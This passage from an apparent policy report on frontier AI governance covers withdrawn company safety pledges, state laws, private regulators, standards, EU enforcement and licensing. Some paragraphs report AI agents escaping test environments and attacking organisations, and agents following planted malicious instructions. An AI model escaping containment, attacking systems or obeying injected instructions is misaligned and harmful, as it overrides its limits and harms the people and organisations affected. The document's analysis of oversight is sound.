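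But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duties. Its text says that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### Promises that companies withdrew

OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024 but still forbade people to use its models to harm others or develop weapons. It said that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security uses fitted its mission, such as its work with DARPA, the American military's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. The DARPA project explains the change, but the wish for simplicity hardly does, since a ban on military use is about as simple as a rule can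 be.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon on analysing drone footage, Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supported national security. Google kept a more general promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It can therefore decide case by case on projects that the 2018 promises would have ruled out.

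By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had also moved away from earlier bans on military applications. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's best-known change, which concerned its own conduct more than its customers', was to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development and deployment. It did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 version defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

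When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, risk reports with rules for outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Amodei later defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

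The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that a company that stops development alone falls behind its competitors and does little to reduce the overall risk. It describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and give every company more reason to loosen again. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned their own pledges to pause.

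Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a more candid defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. If he is right, Anthropic didn't break its promise, but the promise had never given outsiders the protection many of them thought it did. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

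In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic's policies always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its current products could do.

Developers sometimes restrict their models despite competitive pressure. No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview or to filter biology so strictly in Fable 5. Companies can ban harassment with almost no loss of business, but they seem most willing to give up promises when keeping them would mean losing a large customer, such as an army, or their place at the frontier.

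### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests.

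The signatories included safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Investors do not seem to have been deterred, since the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

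In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it was challenging the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei had answered similar charges a month earlier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine complaints. These included Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the end of its pledges to pause, its leaked draft of a federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a remark after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

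Amodei accepted that Anthropic had handled some of these matters badly, including the remark and the draft bill. But he thought the company's sacrifices for safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He mentioned its support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, its strict biology filters, and the delay to Mythos. He also argued that a company at the frontier has much more influence over the rest of the industry.

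The two sides can both be partly right about lobbying because they are talking about different bills. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger Californian law than the one that passed. Mowshowitz judged the leaked federal draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced it would be better than no bill.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses the argument about influence. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice, which correspond to the payoffs in the table.

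The statement is compatible with the safety ratings, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, both signed it, as did one of the seven experts behind the index that ranked Anthropic first. More important for anyone designing a regime, the highest-rated developer gave up its main promise to stop and said competition was part of the reason.

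### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Some American states have responded by making parts of self-regulation compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

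A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it would reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it takes account of recognised standards. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

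Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it was the first state law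 to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

These laws make it harder for a company to announce a framework and then ignore it, but the fines are small. In the invented example, a firm gains $4 billion a year by loosening its restrictions, so a regulator would have to prove more than 4,000 violations at $1 million each to make that unprofitable. Anthropic's share sale raised about 81,000 times the maximum fine. A lawsuit from the attorney general might hurt a company's reputation more than its finances, which matters if its customers are hospitals and banks.

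Developers can also reduce their legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework under SB 53, and vague wording adds to the uncertainty. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. With two documents, a company can make ambitious promises in one and limit its legal exposure to the other. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

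SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. The law doesn't require developers to make such commitments, or to keep them in the next version of their frameworks. Illinois's auditors will be more useful if they can judge whether a framework is good as well as whether the company followed it.

SB 53 also leaves developers free to choose which uses they permit. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. OpenAI could have removed its military ban under this law, provided it described the new rules accurately.

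SB 53 does not cover most misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An intruder who used a model to break into one hospital and steal its records would probably fall far short of that threshold. The company still decides whether to answer the request about the hospital's software.

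### Private regulators that developers choose to join

Ball proposes something between self-regulation and a government agency. A legislature would set up a commission to license private regulators that had technical and legal expertise and were independent of the industry. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could stay out of the system or choose one of these regulators, which would certify it and audit it once a year.

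Ball took much of the idea from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Several private regulators would compete, so they would have a reason to keep costs down and try new methods, such as having AI agents monitor compliance. One might specialise in open-weight models, which need different safeguards.

Developers would join to get protection from lawsuits. Under American tort law, people can sue those who wrongfully harm them, and Ball thinks frontier developers almost certainly face some such liability already. Suppose an intruder uses a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to prevent it. A certified developer would be protected unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if an agent escaped its test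 environment and began defrauding people.

Ball compares AI to other technologies that a whole economy depends on. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because legislators decided that regulation would handle such harm better. The comparison is weaker for hosted models, because their developers already filter requests and could have refused the intruder's, whereas a phone company doesn't listen to calls to decide which ones to connect.

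Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax regulator, and B's poorly supervised model then causes a disaster. A would lose its protection too, although it had done nothing wrong. Each company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, and perhaps to complain when a competitor with the same regulator cut corners.

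Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Even then, officials might overlook the negligence rather than use it. If three of the largest developers had the same regulator, the commission would have to expose all three to lawsuits at once, and they would lobby hard against it.

The incentive to join also depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts decide that developers aren't responsible for what customers do, the protection is worth nothing, so developers have no reason to accept an audit. If courts hold them responsible for a great deal, the protection could be worth more than the $4 billion that a firm in the example gains by loosening its restrictions. Much of that benefit would come at the expense of the hospital, which would lose the chance to recover its losses from the only party likely to have the money. Ball suggests that legislators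 could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. They could also replace it with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

A private regulator could set rules for requests like the one about hospital software, because monitoring for illicit use is among the safeguards Ball wants the system to encourage. It could require evidence that a tester had the owner's permission, and check during its audit that the developer had asked for that evidence. Ball would limit the commission to physical harm and loss of property, so that officials could not use it for other political purposes. Developers would still decide whether to allow political campaigning and most other disputed but lawful uses.

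## What consensus standards can and cannot do

Each private regulator in Ball's plan would write its own standards. Companies, their customers and other interested parties can also write a standard together, and if they follow certain procedures, the result is a consensus standard. Engineers have long written standards this way for things like screw threads and electrical wiring. For frontier AI, a standard could specify how to test a model for hacking ability or how to guard its weights. Regulators would then have something more precise to enforce than a company's own promises.

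### Five conditions for consensus

*OMB Circular A-119*, which the Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016, contains the American government's definition of consensus standards. The circular tells federal agencies how to use private standards and aims to reduce their reliance on "government-unique" ones.

Under this definition, a standards body must be open, so that anyone with an interest can take part and see how the process works, and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. It must also provide due process, which means giving participants notice of meetings, enough time to study drafts, access to one another's objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts. Anyone who thinks the body has broken its own procedures can appeal. Participants must reach general agreement, but it doesn't have to be unanimous. The body must consider every objection but can overrule it.

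If the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, agreed among themselves on a set of hacking tests, the result would not be a consensus standard, because hospitals and independent security researchers would have had no part in the decision. This would be true even if the tests were excellent.

The distinction can matter in court. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit that NSS, a company that tests security software, brought against AMTSO, a body that sets standards for such tests, and Symantec, one of its main members. NSS accused them of a kind of anticompetitive conduct that American courts condemn without asking whether it did harm. Symantec replied that a 2004 Act protects standards bodies from such claims. The Department of Justice urged the court not to dismiss NSS's claims, because the Act protects only bodies whose procedures have the same five attributes,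 and whether AMTSO's did was in dispute. AI developers that wrote the tests for their own models could face the same problem.

### From a first draft to a legal text

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write many of the standards that support European Union law. Their members are national standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by requesting a standard. The national bodies then appoint experts to a joint committee. The committee for AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021.

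When the experts finish a draft, CEN and CENELEC put it out for public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body. The members then vote, and the two organisations ratify the text. The European Commission had seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21 in February 2026, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. These officials explain the law to the experts but don't vote or write the text.

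The Commission then checks whether the standard does what the law requires. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible, meaning that two laboratories testing the same product should get the same result. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A national government or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

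### Managing a company and testing a model

Some standards describe how to run an organisation, and others describe how to test a product. A standard for crash helmets, for example, specifies how to strike the helmet and how much of the impact may reach the head if the helmet is to pass.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit themselves and correct what they find. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation does these things, and Anthropic has had a certificate since January 2025. But the standard does not limit what a model may be able to do. A developer could be certified even if it had released a model that can break into a hospital's network.

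The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems have a quality management system, because the standard and the Act differ in what they mean by risk and in what the management system is for. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company that sold a profitable but discriminatory hiring tool might see little risk to its objectives, even though the tool harmed the applicants it rejected.

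CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. They adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 is also a management standard, so it doesn't provide a test with a pass mark.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Nobody has to follow a consensus standard just because it exists. Lawmakers, courts and customers can each give it force, to different degrees.

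The EU's main method is the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a recognised standard is taken to meet the law's requirement unless shown otherwise. The legislature writes a general duty, such as a duty to manage risk, and a standard supplies the details. A company may comply in another way, but must then prove that its way is good enough. Only standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal give a company the presumption. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls such standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

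A legislature can instead incorporate a standard by reference, which means naming it in the law to make it mandatory. American states and cities do this with the National Electrical Code. This method is stricter, but it can tie the law to an old edition. An electrical code may remain adequate for years, whereas a test of AI hacking ability can become too easy within months.

In a negligence case, a standard can serve as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If an intruder used a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sued the developer, the hospital's lawyers could cite any accepted test the developer had skipped. A developer that had run every accepted test would have a good argument, though not a complete defence. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to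 receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court said a whole industry could fall behind in adopting sensible precautions.

Some statutes make this kind of evidence more valuable. Under Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

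Customers can also make a standard a condition of purchase. Walls & Ceilings' *Alternatives to LEED* gives LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings, as an example of the standards that Circular A-119 encourages federal agencies to use. A hospital chain could buy AI only from developers certified to a security standard. This needs no new law, but it protects only what buyers care about. The chain has good reason to insist that a developer keep patient data safe, and less reason to pay extra so that the same model can't help someone attack another hospital.

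California's SB 53 uses a weaker method than any of these. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name a standard or require developers to adopt one. A developer could truthfully write that it had considered the existing standards and found none suitable for frontier models. SB 53 goes further for incident reports, where the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead.

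### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements unless their models are among the most powerful.

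The required documentation includes the model's acceptable use policy, though the Act leaves the policy's content to the developer. Developers who fill in a form that accompanies the EU's guidance either link to the policy or state that none exists.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. Most of these duties are too general to follow without guidance. A developer needs to know, for example, how much protection against theft is enough.

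Standards are supposed to answer such questions, but nobody has started writing them for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any. JTC 21's work covers high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants.

In the meantime, the Commission points developers to its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the Parliament's briefing points out that the Code can't create a presumption of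 conformity.

The Code is more specific than the Act but still leaves a lot to interpretation. For example, its eighth commitment covers who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, is entirely about how to interpret that commitment. A developer must assign four responsibilities: owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, independently checking that the system works, and overseeing all of it. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report adds a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, drawing on good practice in other safety-critical industries.

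An inspector could check whether a company has appointed someone to each role. Checking whether the culture is healthy would be much harder, and a company could meet the whole commitment without changing what its models do.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year after they began to apply, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on 2 August. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

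For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. That is still less than the $4 billion that the firm in the earlier hypothetical example gained by loosening its restrictions, so the power to take a model off the market may be the stronger deterrent.

The first cases may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or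 slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act extends that far. If it doesn't, a developer would have fewer duties under the Act while testing a dangerous model than after releasing a safer version of it.

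The lack of standards makes the Commission's job harder. If a recognised standard specified how to isolate an AI agent during a hacking test, investigators could check what each company did against it. Without one, they have to argue from general duties and the Code, and the companies can reply that nobody had agreed what counted as adequate isolation.

### One requirement, from the law to a test score

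The same gap appears when a developer tries to measure a model's hacking ability. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code lists cyberattacks among the risks every signatory must assess, and this includes finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically. But the developer chooses its own tests, defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers a given level acceptable.

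There is no consensus standard for testing AI models, so developers, government institutes and research groups run different tests and report results that are hard to compare. Epoch AI, for instance, had to combine about 15 tests to compare Claude Mythos Preview with other models.

The same test can give opposite results if nobody has agreed on how to run it. Suppose a model passes if it has no more than a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a simulated hospital network. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The table shows the results for two invented models.

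| Attempts allowed | Model A, 1% chance per attempt | Model B, 5% chance per attempt | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | Both |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | A only |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Neither |

An attacker can usually try many times, so a test that allows one attempt would be misleading. Small tests are also unreliable. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

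A standard would also have to specify which tools the model can use, how much computing power it gets, whether anyone is defending the network and whether the developer's filters are on. Fable 5 failed Anthropic's hacking tasks with its filters on. That result is evidence about the public service, but not about what a thief could do with the weights.

Agreement on all these details would still not determine the pass mark. A 10 per cent chance of breaking into a hospital's network might be tolerable if the hospital could restore its systems within an hour, but not if patients would go without treatment for a week. Engineers can estimate both outcomes, but somebody else has to decide how much risk the public should accept.

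### The American testing centre

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does much of this measurement work. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The centre tests models for dangers to national security, including hacking, and developers have given it access under voluntary agreements.

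In 2025 its tests found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The same year, its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them.

In early 2026 the centre also published draft guidance on running automated tests of language models and began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its documents are not consensus standards, since a government agency wrote them, but a standards committee could adopt parts of them. The centre could also use tests that an open committee had agreed on.

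A government laboratory has one clear advantage over such a committee because it can use classified information about how real attackers work, which nobody could share in an open meeting. Publishing the test questions is also a problem, because developers could train a model on them and get a high score that meant little. A committee could publish the method and let a trusted laboratory keep the questions secret, as examination boards do.

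### Slow drafting

The most obvious criticism of the European process is that it is slow. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard.

In May 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. An employer's tool for ranking job applicants will now have to meet those rules from December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028.

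JTC 21's standards are late partly because its job is unusually hard. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, describes it as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The Commission has also asked it to standardise things for which no state of the art exists, so it sometimes has to work out what good engineers should do, which is harder than writing down what they already do. Smith adds that other European standards have been late too.

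In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they asked for a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can work faster, but everyone else has less influence over the wording, which weakens the claim that the result reflects a broad consensus.

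The timing is worse for frontier models. The first request for high-risk standards came more than three years before the first standard. If standards for general-purpose models took as long, a request made in January 2027 would lead to the first one in mid-2030. By then the tests would have to cover models several generations newer than those the drafters started with.

### Who writes the standards

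Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry, but in its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

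The balance may have changed, or the questionnaire may have missed some of the industry's experts. Outsiders can't easily check, because viewing the results requires a login and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The figure is also hard to interpret because a consultant counted as an independent expert may have AI companies as clients.

Headcounts don't measure influence either. A large developer can pay several people to attend every meeting for years. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The consumer group receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, not just those for AI. Their influence varies. The small-business group leads the part of JTC 21 that drafted the quality management standard, while the environmental group seems mostly to observe.

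The Commission argues that industry must be heavily involved because it has the technical knowledge and will have to follow the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, since these would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to allow these companies on the committee, but it doesn't justify hiding whom each expert works for.

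### Secret drafts and standards for sale

CEN and CENELEC's members help fund their work by selling standards, so people may have to buy a document to find out how to comply with the law. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest justified disclosing some standards that the Commission had refused to release to two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). The court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects.

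The Commission accepts that the ruling covers finished standards it has cited, but says it doesn't cover drafts or the minutes of meetings, and that releasing these would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub says that following the work used to require access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes. The contributor built a free website to track the drafts.

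The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested how to do so.

The Commission's review protects the public against a standard that plainly contradicts the law. It is less useful when a draft makes a questionable choice that the law allows, because the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. In those cases, outsiders would need to see the discussion early enough to object. The public enquiry gives them one chance, after the experts have settled most of the text.

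### When a technical choice is a political one

In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU not to use standards for some tasks, such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. Technical documents can settle such questions without appearing to. For example, a committee of engineers can specify how to compare the results for men and women from a tool that ranks job applicants. If the committee also writes that a difference of up to 5 per cent is acceptable, it has decided how much discrimination the law allows.

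Supporters of standards can reply that someone has to choose a number, and that legislators rarely have the time or knowledge to do it. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard. It would be better for legislators to set the acceptable difference and for engineers to specify how to measure it.

Consensus standards work better for testing and security than for deciding which uses to permit. Developers, customers and regulators all benefit from knowing what a model can do, even if they disagree about what to do about it. They also broadly agree that criminals shouldn't be able to steal the model's weights, and they can draw on long-established methods for protecting computers.

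Standards could help show the public that a company's model weights are adequately protected without revealing how to defeat the protections. Wang and colleagues found that companies disclose little about how they protect their weights. Some companies may have good reasons for secrecy, but an auditor could examine the protections in private and certify that they meet a published standard.

No test can settle whether a model should write leaflets for a political campaign. Members of a standards committee could agree about what the model does and still disagree about whether to allow it. They might then adopt a rule vague enough for everyone to accept, such as one against "irresponsible" political use, which each developer would interpret differently. China's standard for generative AI does list content that developers must keep out, but the state decides what belongs on the list.

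Competing developers who agree on which lawful customers to turn away also face a legal risk in the United States. A rejected customer could call the agreement a boycott, and the case against AMTSO shows that calling the group a standards body doesn't automatically protect it.

A standard could still make use restrictions easier to apply. It could define terms such as "penetration testing", so that a cloud company selling models from seven developers would not have to interpret seven lists. It could also specify what counts as proof of permission for a security test. The proof might name the system's owner, list the machines to be tested, give the dates and carry a signature that the developer can verify.

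Such a standard would let a developer that received the request about the hospital's software check within seconds whether the hospital had agreed to a test. The developer or a government would still have to decide whether a tester with valid permission may use the model to write working exploits.

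## How a government licence for frontier models would work

Under a licensing regime, a government agency would help decide who may use a frontier model to write exploits before the developer released it. The agency could attach conditions to the licence and later change or withdraw it.

Some of the first requests for licences came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as Tom Wheeler recounts in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). A month earlier Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had asked senators for a licensing regime with guarantees of security before deployment. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers that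 managed their risks, tested models before deployment, controlled their training data and reported harmful incidents. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites these proposals and details how such a system could work.

In 2023, Bengio and colleagues proposed licensing for a narrower group of models. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, such as ones that could escape human control, and to pause that development if worrying abilities appeared. Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous.

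### When a company would have to apply

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Gregory Smith, 2024) divides the making of a model into three stages, each of which could need a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead require a single licence at deployment and refuse it to a company that had trained its model carelessly. But the refusal would come too late if a foreign government had already stolen the weights from a poorly guarded data centre.

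Salvador's plan covers training and deployment, and its structure is modelled mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical agency within the Department of Energy would run the plan and would approve the data centres as part of the application to train.

Suppose a company called Alder wants to train a model, Alder 4, and release it to the public. It must first work out whether it needs a licence. Salvador's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Engineers can estimate a training run's computation in advance as roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Alder 4 will use 1 trillion parameters for each token and train on 50 trillion tokens, so its training will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold.

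A threshold like this can miss smaller but very capable models, such as o1-mini, so Salvador would also let the agency call in models with unusual designs or abilities.

A threshold in dollars has a different weakness, because it covers fewer models as computation gets cheaper. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computation at the market price of cloud computing. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, Alder's run takes about 208 million chip-hours and costs about $417 million. If the price fell below 48 cents an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer cover the model, even though the model would be just as capable. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the bill's definitions every year, which could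 fix this.

Lawmakers could use a capability threshold instead, but it wouldn't work for a licence to train, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained.

### One developer's application

Alder begins by telling the agency how much computation it plans to use. The agency appoints a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts. Alder then submits an application in which it describes the model's design and training data, gives a timetable, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. It also lists its safety measures and names the data centres, which must be secure enough for a model with the predicted abilities.

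The board pays most attention to the predictions. If Alder predicts too much ability, it has to pay for security it doesn't need, and if it predicts too little, the board may interrupt the training. For example, if Alder expects the half-trained model to complete 20 to 35 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and it completes 60 per cent, Alder must revise its forecast. The board can then demand tighter security, or pause the run if it would not have authorised the training on the new forecast.

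Training takes months, and Salvador would use that time to settle what Alder has to prove about the model. The agency takes the lead on the certification basis, a document that lists every requirement the model must meet before release. Alder plans an experiment or argument to show that the model meets each one. The requirements should be as specific as possible, but a list of specific tests can miss a danger that nobody thought of and still look reassuring. Salvador suggests relying more on general principles in the first versions, while officials are still learning.

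Once the model is ready, Alder runs the experiments. The agency repeats a sample of them without telling Alder in advance which ones, and it can add tests that no developer has seen. It needs full access to the weights to do this. It also has to make sure that the model it tests is the one Alder will release, which Salvador considers a significant challenge.

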